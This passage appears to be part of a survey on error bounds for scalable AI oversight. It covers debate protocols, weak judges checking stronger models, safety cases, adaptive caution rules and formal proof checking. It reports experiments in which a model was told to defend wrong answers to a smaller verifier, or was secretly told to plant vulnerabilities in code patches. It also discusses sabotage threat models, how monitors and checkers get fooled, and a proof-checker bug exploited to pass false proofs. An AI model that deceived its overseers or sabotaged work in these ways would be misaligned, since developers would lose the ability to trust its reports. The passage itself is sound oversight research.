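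Zhang and colleagues also point out that c must hold against a model whose answers are accurate but arranged to be harder for the person to check. An average success rate is no evidence for such a bound. Suppose reviewers carry out 95% of Freivalds' checks correctly when the numbers are neatly laid out. Five checks then seem to limit the soundness error to 4%. If a hostile model can lower the reviewers' success rate to 50% by scattering the numbers across a long reply, the bound rises to 24%.

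A developer can limit the model's influence over how hard the comparison is by having a program display the records in a fixed format. This works for schedules and matrices, but it is much harder when the material under review is an argument in prose.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

In training, the judge's verdicts also teach the debaters what counts as a correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mistakes the debaters make while they learn. In each round, they receive a question, propose an answer and exchange arguments, and then the judge gives a verdict. They never see the true answer, and they know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges.

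Let d be the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner with a fixed strategy can guarantee when the judge always follows the true standard. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the verdict can be arbitrarily wrong in k rounds, then for every d there are learning problems in which every learner makes on the order of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer label after each round, k wrong labels lead to at most k + √(kL) + L mistakes, up to constant factors in the last two terms, where L is the measure of difficulty that corresponds to d.

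The proof uses a guessing game with one question, whose answer is either 0 or 1. The debaters have 4d possible arguments. If the true answer is 0, the judge says 0 whatever they argue. If it is 1, exactly one secret argument convinces the judge to say 1. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can try all of them in 2d rounds. If they alternate between proposing 0 and 1 during those rounds, they make d mistakes.

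An adversary now suppresses the first k verdicts of 1, so the debaters must try each argument k + 1 times before ruling it out. For d = 10 and k = 10, this strategy takes 220 rounds instead of 20 and makes 110 mistakes instead of 10. A wrong verdict adds so many rounds and mistakes because it can hide the one piece of evidence that would have ended the search, whereas in ordinary online learning the next label provides fresh evidence.

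Suppose the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds over a long training run. An ordinary learner's error rate approaches 1%, but in a debate problem with d = 10, the error rate can stay on the order of 10%. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, where k is the number of rounds the judge gets wrong. With d = 10 and a 1% judge error rate, this limit is larger than the total number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only when the judge errs in fewer than one round in 160.

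Another of their examples combines shared weaknesses with misleading arguments. The true answer is the same for every question, and one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict three times out of four. If they propose the answer that most earlier verdicts favoured, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, only half of all verdicts are correct. The verdicts then carry no information about the true answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time, however long they train. A learner that saw labels of which a third were wrong could still find the true answer by following the majority.

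These lower bounds apply even to debaters that cooperate to find the truth, so debaters that oppose each other can't do better. The bounds are for the hardest learning problems, though, and a real judge may be easier to learn from. Nobody has estimated d for human judgement.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

A 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate protocol for shared errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob, who argues against the claim, marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with his own.

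If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't benefit from human error. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds when the answers to a fraction ε of questions are wrong.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and a task has 1,000 questions, so Bob can reverse ten answers. If 700 of 1,000 studies support a conclusion, a majority still supports it after he reverses ten. If the task is to check a contract with 1,000 passages, Bob needs to reverse only one answer, so an honest Alice always loses. The protocol prevents false acceptances, but it also rejects every true claim that depends on all the details.

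The judge's error rate, ε, is harder to measure than the example suggests because it depends on which questions are asked. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may ask very different questions, and if half of them come from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

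Counting over a very broad range of questions causes the opposite problem. A commenter on the post pointed out that the answers relevant to any one claim are then a tiny share of the total, so Bob can mark them all. Even the argument with 700 supportive studies would fail.

The same commenter asked how anyone could determine ε when the true answers are unknown. One suggestion was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions again. This catches mistakes that come from haste or lack of knowledge, but not mistakes the experts share. The other was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This sets ε by how cautious developers can be while keeping the protocol useful, so ε may be smaller than the share of questions people actually get wrong.

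The protocol also isn't practical yet. Bob can't write down a mark for every possible question, so the post suggests saving a copy of him before the debate, asking it about each question as it comes up, and resetting it after every answer. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which questions might matter, and the post leaves open how a debater with limited computing power could do that.

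## Can error rates be measured instead of proved?

A developer who can't prove an error bound can still run a protocol on questions with known answers and count the mistakes. This works for the completeness error, at least on average. The designer has fixed the honest strategy, so the developer only needs to run it on a sample of true claims and count how many the verifier rejects.

The soundness error also covers cheating strategies that nobody has tried. If the best strategy tried so far fools the verifier 9% of the time, the soundness error is at least about 9%, but it could be as high as 100%. A measured fooling rate therefore estimates a lower bound on the soundness error, but not an upper bound.

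### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one language model question another about its answers. In their protocol, called prover-verifier deliberation:

1. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
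3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier reaches no verdict in 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

In the figures below, an answer counts as accepted only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The verifier chooses its own challenges and follows no prescribed checks, so the previous section's theorems about human reviewers don't cover this verifier.

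Zhang and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the prover's first answer was right, so they could estimate each kind of error separately. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the prover was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 right answers, so the completeness error was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 41%. It also accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers, so the soundness error was 15%.

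Those wrong answers were honest mistakes. To test deliberate lies, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. In a second test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted 18.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 198 is 5.5% to 14.0%. The soundness error is therefore probably at least 5.5%, but 14.0% is an upper bound only on how often this one strategy works with these two models on this kind of question.

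The difference between 12 and 18 may be due to chance (p = 0.307). This p-value implies that only three questions led to a false acceptance in both tests. So 27 questions, or 14%, led to one at least once, and trying more strategies could raise that number but not lower it.

Honest mistakes got through more often than lies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 47 mistakes were on questions that Sonnet found hard, while the lies covered all 198, including easy ones where a wrong answer is difficult to defend. A model that lied only when it expected to succeed would probably have a higher success rate than one that had to lie every time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that such tests assume that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

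The estimated false acceptance rate for the same pair of models on the same questions ranges from 15% to 52%. Besides the 15% result, Sedoc and colleagues' figures imply that in other runs Haiku accepted 24 of 46 wrong answers (52%), or 13 of 40 (33%) when its instructions required at least one challenge before accepting.

A second check can reduce false acceptances. Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet answer each question eight times. Also requiring all eight samples to agree would have cut false acceptances from 13 to 4, but it would have reduced the number of right answers accepted from 116 to 103. This check helps against mistakes that vary between attempts, but a deliberately deceptive model can give the same wrong answer all eight times.

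### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs 300 attacks and the verifier catches them all. If each attack succeeded with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 1.0%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that these attacks succeed at most 1.0% of the time. If n attacks all fail, the bound is about 3/n, so showing that an attack works less than once in a million tries takes about three million runs.

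The runs also have to be independent. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that turn a maths problem into many variants and compute their answers. Experts checked 209 variants and found no errors, which gives a bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the variants came from only 149 original problems, and one faulty program could spoil every variant of its problem. Counting each problem once raises the bound to 2.0%. Similarly, 300 attacks that reuse 30 questions may count as only 30 independent runs, which would raise the bound to 9.5%.

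A stricter verifier will often make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. For each modified problem with no known answer, Cheng and colleagues asked a model to judge five proposed answers, some deliberately altered, and kept the problem if at least four judgements were right. On 50 calibration items, this rule made one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five judgements to be right made no false acceptances but 14 false rejections. Even if all 50 items had been faulty, zero false acceptances would be compatible with a false acceptance rate of 5.8%.

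All these calculations assume that the answer key is correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 medical exam questions, and they spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The researchers had picked questions that a language model mostly got wrong, which may also have favoured questions with a faulty key. If 2% of the answers labelled "wrong" are right, even a perfect verifier will appear to accept 2% of false claims, so the test can't measure error rates much below 2%.

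Software faults can also distort the count. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes debate experiments in which a small judge's measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points after it debated with a stronger one. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. It didn't log when this happened, so the paper treats the gains as only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues did log these failures. In 4 of their 396 runs with a lying prover, the software couldn't read the prover's reply and counted the answer as rejected.

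Tests can bound the error rate of one particular prover, which is a much weaker guarantee than soundness against every strategy. The bound holds after testing only if the developer does not update the model, the questions come from the same mix as in the test, and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How reliable is an accepted answer?

Someone who uses an accepted answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of answers that were right before the verifier looked at them. In terms of odds:

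odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted) / (share of wrong answers accepted)

On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet gave 151 right answers and 47 wrong ones, so the odds that an answer was right were 3.2 to 1. Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied those odds by 4.5. That made them 14.4 to 1, meaning 94% of accepted answers were right.

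The table includes other pairs of models and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Right before checking | Right if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 76% | 94% |
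| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 77% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 96% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 19% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 42% | 59% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover on GPQA Diamond, 97% of the answers the verifier accepted were right, compared with 96% of all the prover's answers, so filtering by the verifier barely improved accuracy.

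On Humanity's Last Exam, only 15% of the answers Haiku accepted were right, compared with 19% of all answers. The lower base rate explains part of the drop from 94%. If Haiku had kept its GPQA error rates, about 51% of accepted answers would have been right. But its error rates also got worse, and they sum to 1.07, slightly above the 1 expected if it had ignored the prover. The shortfall could still be chance, since the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers just includes zero. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

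Results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a false acceptance rate isn't enough by itself. Gemini accepted a larger share of wrong answers than Haiku did (37% against 32%), but its acceptance was informative because it also accepted 73% of the right ones. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which tests juries of models on database queries, reports the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers. It also reports the difference between them, Youden's J, which equals 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Haiku's J is 0.52 on GPQA Diamond and −0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam.

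Developers can also use the two rates to correct a judge's verdicts on questions without known answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the rates from a small labelled set, then calculates the rate of verdicts to expect from the judge on other data. The correction fails if the rates change between datasets. For example, Haiku accepted 31% of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone who relied on its GPQA rates would have concluded that 31% were right, but only 19% were.

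The prover also controls the base rate. In the tests with deliberate lies, that rate was zero, so all 30 answers that Haiku accepted were wrong. The 94% figure applies only while the prover is trying to answer correctly.

### Counting both errors in debates

The best-known experiments on debate between language models date from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text the questions were about. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weak judge could see all the material. Both studies mainly measured how often the judge was right, which combines the two kinds of error.

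*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the two error rates separately. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and argues for its solution. In the debate version, a critic also says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. No model has to defend a position it considers false. The researchers can check every solution automatically.

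The first two columns of figures give false acceptances as a share of all cases. That share depends on how often the strong model was wrong, so the last two columns divide by the number of wrong and right solutions.

| Strong model and judge | Task | False acceptances, no critic | False acceptances, debate | Wrong solutions accepted in debate | Right solutions rejected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
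| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% | 8.3% | 22% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% | 18.5% | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0% | 8.7% | 33% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5% | 13.5% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3% | 14.9% | 43% | 11% |

Debate clearly reduced false acceptances for three of the five pairs, but the judges in those pairs still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, even though no model was trying to deceive them. With Opus, the judge was right in 81% of debates but accepted 47% of the wrong solutions.

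Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. They reviewed correct verdicts from the gpt-oss pair and found that the judge did some checking of its own in 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 31% of those reached with one. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument. They tested only five pairs, so the two conditions for debate to help are only a plausible hypothesis so far.

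A correct rejection isn't always evidence of good judgement either. Recchia and colleagues note that most oversight experiments check the judge's verdict but not whether the judge found the real flaw. When Qwen3-4B was the judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, an AI reviewer classed 30% to 75% of its correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because Qwen3-4B hadn't done the work to justify them. Such a judge may well accept the next solution with the same flaw.

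A protocol can also improve accuracy while giving the judge almost no role. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two models try to settle their disagreement together. On questions where the models started with different answers and one was right, the judge's accuracy was 62.1%, against 49.2% for debate. But the models nearly always agreed in the end, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right. If both models settle on a false answer, this judge gives almost no protection. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest.

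### From one decision to a million

An error rate that looks small in a test can still mean many failures in use. Three hundred test runs without an error can rule out only error rates above about 1%. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of false claims and a system makes a million decisions. If one decision in 100 involves a false claim, the verifier accepts 100 of the 10,000 false claims. If a dishonest model makes all million claims false, the verifier accepts 10,000. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of accepting at least one of a million false claims is 63%.

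By contrast, if the judge's answers are right and the model keeps no notes, the proved bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ for the rewinding protocol means that the chance of at least one of a million false claims getting through is at most about one in a million.

Repeated decisions also give the overseer more chances to catch a lying model. If the developer shuts down a model the first time Haiku rejects one of its lies, the more successful lying strategy gets only 0.1 lies accepted on average before the shutdown. But Haiku also rejects a third of right answers, so a rejection alone doesn't reveal a lie. The developer would have to investigate every rejection, and if the model rarely lied, most would be false alarms.

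Adding model judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 73 of the 84 cases where a specialised decision model was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models matched its wrong verdict. A dishonest prover could also exploit biases that the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

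### A safety case that allows for errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the system through debate and would have to defend four claims:

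1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

The theorems about debate are relevant to the second claim. The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions before the next round of training. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over T decisions exceeds that of an aligned system by an amount that grows no faster than ρk√T. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises the bound only tenfold. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that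 the bound is useless.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit what the system can do. One copy advises developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research report. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements.

An error rate also does not specify which reports are false. If ε is 1%, up to ten of 1,000 reports may be false. That may be tolerable if the false reports recommend a slightly worse way to store data, but not if one of them certifies that the company's next model is safe. The fourth claim has to hold even if a dishonest system puts its errors where they do the most harm.

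Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. One gap is in the first claim, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the models explore all the well-rewarded strategies. One of their ideas is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. But the opponent may simply have failed to find the winning reply, just as a tester may fail to find the best attack.

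### Setting a failure rate in advance

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't try to establish an error rate beforehand. They adjust the system as failures occur, using a statistical approach called conformal decision theory. An agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of the options must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score the actions, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

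usefulness − λ × penalty

A higher λ makes the system more cautious. After each action, the system observes the loss, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the failure rate the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions offset one failure.

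If λ is large enough, the system always chooses the fallback and no further failures occur. Every failure pushes λ up, so only a limited number can happen before it reaches that level. If the level is λ̄ and λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, then after T decisions

failures ≤ αT + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

The failure rate thus falls to α or below in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The developer doesn't need to know how often the overseers err. If the overseers are bad at distinguishing harmful actions from the fallback, λ rises and the system becomes less useful.

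Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and with probability 1/2 it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The overseers were ten separate calls to Haiku, each of which saw the patch and four random files. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29% of the issues but let through a vulnerability in 55% of cases. Always choosing the fallback, a minimal patch, solved 12% and let through none. With a target of 5%, the system let through vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. Across the targets they tried, from 1% to 25%, the actual rate stayed within four percentage points of the target.

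The guarantee concerns the average over many decisions, whereas a soundness error applies to each false claim. A target of 5% still allowed 15 vulnerable patches. Over a million decisions, a target of 1% allows 10,000 failures, and the bound counts each failure as a loss of 1, however much harm it does. Overman and Bayati therefore describe the method as less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

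The system also needs feedback on whether each action caused a loss. If this feedback is delayed or contains random errors, the bound still holds but is somewhat weaker. But if people overlook half of all failures at random, keeping the recorded rate at 5% means a true rate of 10%. If an agent can choose failures that nobody will notice, λ keeps falling while the harm continues.

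## What if no one can specify a correct answer?

The soundness error is a maximum over false claims and the completeness error concerns true ones, so neither is defined unless someone has specified which claims are true. A developer can still record that a verifier accepts 70% of the claims it checks, but can't tell how many of those acceptances are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' model of human review assumes a fixed rule that labels every statement true or false, and it excludes statements without a definite truth value.

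The running example of Li and colleagues shows how much such a rule has to settle. An AI agent receives data and a broad social science question, and returns a paper and the code behind it. If the question is whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state, the agent has to choose which countries and years to include, how to measure support and what to control for, and often more than one choice is reasonable. It also has to follow unwritten rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then presenting the most surprising one as its finding.

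Human researchers disagree widely on such questions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a project in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and got very different estimates. In its own experiments, AI agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and still chose different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining years.

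The evidence on whether an agent's opinions affect its results is mixed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a weaker effect in 20 runs of Claude Code and Codex on an immigration question. Telling the agents to hold anti-immigration views changed their methods, but not their overall estimates or final verdicts. Either way, many analyses are defensible, so "is this paper correct?" has no answer until someone specifies which analyses count as correct.

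### Agreement with the judge

Theorems about debate avoid this problem by making human judgement the standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define true claims as those for which an agreed procedure, which can consult a human oracle, outputs "yes". The error bounds then hold relative to that oracle.

That can be a useful guarantee. A reader who trusts a particular panel of statisticians learns what the procedure would conclude if the panel answered every question in it, even though the panel answers only a few. The developer has to name the panel, because a different panel may define a different set of true claims.

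But the theorems guarantee agreement with the panel, not correctness. Suppose a study's conclusion is false because a common way of filling in missing survey answers biased the result, but the panel would approve the method. The conclusion counts as true under the definition, so a protocol with a completeness error of 0 will always accept it when a model defends it as prescribed. When the panel would approve a false claim, a lower completeness error makes the protocol more likely to accept it.

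Suppose the procedure would endorse 10% of the false conclusions in a set of studies. With a soundness error of 1%, the protocol could accept up to 10.9% of those false conclusions. Reducing the soundness error to zero would only lower this limit to 10%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want a small amount of human judgement to be enough to check any solution that people could verify through "extremely extensive human reflection". The standard is then what people would endorse after working through the whole argument, even though nobody does so. This standard addresses mistakes made in haste. A reader who skims the paper may not notice that the agent dropped an inconvenient country, but a thorough procedure would include a question about it.

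However, some mistakes survive any amount of reflection. Someone also has to choose the procedure, because the theorem requires a single one and two careful reviewers might read different parts of the literature and reach opposite conclusions. Testing whether a protocol meets this standard is hard too, because a developer can compare its verdicts with the results of full reflection only on tasks small enough for people to work through completely.

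### What a checked proof establishes

Mathematics seems to need no human judge, because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a comparison program matched this line to the statement in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

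This is about the best case for a formal guarantee. To know what the proof establishes, a reader needs to understand only the last line, which uses just whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof also relies on much harder concepts, but a mistake in defining one of them couldn't change what the last line means.

A proof checker has almost no soundness error for a theorem as written, but the error isn't exactly zero because checkers are software and can have bugs. In July 2026, the Lean team fixed a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step of a proof (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Ramana Kumar had used it, with AI assistance, to produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to the Lean team's account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

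*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) used another bug to give a very short "proof" of the theorem. The proof used a string function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The bug was not in the kernel, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean could see that it relied on trusting the compiler.

If a prover knows of a bug that lets a false proof pass the whole check, the soundness error is 1. A second checker with different bugs can help. Anthropic used two external checkers, and one of them, nanoda, did not have the July kernel bug. But Lean warns that a single proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once.

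### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal proof says nothing about an informal claim unless the two statements mean the same thing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.) The paper gives three plausible translations into Lean:

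- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point.
- Another omits this condition and is false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set.
- The last reverses the order of two phrases. It states that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

A checker would be right to accept a one-line proof of the last version, but that proof would tell nobody anything about maxima.

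Specialists make such mistakes too. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a collection of formal statements of seven famous problems. A review in September 2026 found that the collection's version of the Hodge conjecture was vacuously true because its definitions left the geometric objects without any points. The collection's version of P versus NP had put every yes-or-no problem into NP, including problems that no computer can solve, so proving that P and NP differ would have been easy and worthless. The maintainers corrected the P versus NP statement and marked the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as invalid targets.

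Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give an idea of how often this matters. They ran an AI agent on 700 problems that a website listed as open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

A checker that perfectly judged answers to the problems as the agent read them would have accepted all 63 answers and made no mistakes under that reading. But it would have accepted 50 of the 187 answers that didn't solve the intended problems, a false acceptance rate of 27%.

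What the author meant may be unclear even from his own wording. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but experts concluded that his formulation was flawed. The graders also disagreed about whether one proof was rigorous enough. Four of five mathematicians accepted it, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement.

Comparing the formal statement with the English theorem can catch some of these errors. In *AIProver* (2026), a model goes through the English clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. It then looks for conditions in the formal statement that the English doesn't contain. This is a sensible precaution, but because a language model makes the comparison, the error rate has to be measured with tests rather than proved.

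### Requirements for software and policies

Most software requirements, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, have no short statement in standard terms. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a formal specification sound if it allows only behaviour that the user wants, and complete if it allows all such behaviour, but only the user knows what that behaviour is.

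In one of their examples, a program takes a list of numbers and should return the last position whose number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the answer for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1.

The researchers had a language model translate this task into logic 30 times. Only five translations were correct. The largest group, with eight, allowed the answer −1 even when a suitable position existed, so choosing the most common translation would have selected a wrong one. These eight specifications were complete but not sound. A faulty program that stops searching too early returns −1 for the list above, and a perfect verifier would accept that result as meeting the specification.

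Dai and colleagues reduce such shared mistakes by having the model write each specification in two specially built formal languages. The languages differ enough that the model can't simply copy the structure of one version into the other. A program accepts the specification only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. The accepted specifications that allowed all the known correct outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on another. Those from the strongest alternative method rejected 92.8% and 78.3%.

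The researchers could calculate these rates because both benchmarks came with reference solutions. A user with a new requirement has no reference solution, and two equivalent specifications can still reflect the same misunderstanding.

Policies are even harder to specify. Suppose a company tells an AI agent not to disclose personal data without good reason. Someone has to define personal data, disclosure and good reason before a program can check whether the agent complies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents' plans, found that automatic translations into formal rules usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. It concludes that verification that relies on these translations "risks false assurance".

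### The rule that combines the answers

Claims in a debate can be in ordinary language, but the debate needs a rule for combining the answers to subclaims. In their proof, Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule gives the right verdict on a claim whenever the answers to its subclaims are right, and they require that people can easily check this.

The rule is therefore a specification too. Suppose 60 of 99 published papers are correct and support a modelling assumption in the immigration study. The assumption passes under a majority rule but fails under a two-thirds rule. If the debaters agree about every paper, Bob has no false answer to expose. If journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, a majority of correct papers could support a false assumption. The proof would still be valid, but its premise about the rule would be false.

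Agreeing on the rule in advance at least stops a model from choosing whichever rule favours its conclusion. Advance agreement also matters for the final verdict. Suppose 12 of 20 defensible analyses show that immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and eight show no effect. Someone has to decide whether this confirms the hypothesis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* separates the choice of methods from the rule that turns estimates into a verdict, and concludes that agents are more vulnerable to bias in the verdict.

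### Questions without a settled answer

The study might end by recommending that governments admit fewer immigrants. People who accept all of its estimates can still disagree with that recommendation because they have different values. The question of whether a poem is good raises a similar difficulty. A developer can instead ask whether two thirds of a given group of readers would prefer it to another poem. That question has a correct answer, but the answer measures the poem's popularity with those readers.

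Complexity theory handles unclear cases with promise problems, which divide claims into clearly true, clearly false and everything else. The error bounds cover only the first two groups, and the verifier may do anything with the rest.

The debate protocol for random human answers has a similar gap, because it guarantees nothing when the agreed procedure outputs "yes" with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Without the gap, the protocol would need far more answers to tell nearly equal probabilities apart.

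A dishonest model can exploit the gap by making only unclear claims, because the verifier by definition makes no error when it accepts one. A user can therefore conclude only that an accepted claim is probably not clearly false.

One remedy is to allow a third verdict. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tells annotators to answer "not decidable" when the source doesn't settle what a statement means. Feng and colleagues set aside 12 of 212 answers as ambiguous, partly because some questions were open-ended. But a verifier that calls every difficult claim unclear will make few errors and be of little use, so its error rates aren't very informative unless the share of claims it sets aside is also reported.

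A correct verdict is not always enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that even honest debates can disclose information they shouldn't.

### Which parts of the study can have an error bound?

A developer can also specify only part of what makes an answer good. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the review can certify that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A schedule without conflicts could still put the main speaker on at six in the morning.

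The table applies the same idea to the immigration study.

| Part of the study | What settles the correct answer | Can it have an error bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The code produces the printed results | Running the code on the stored data | Yes, without a human judge |
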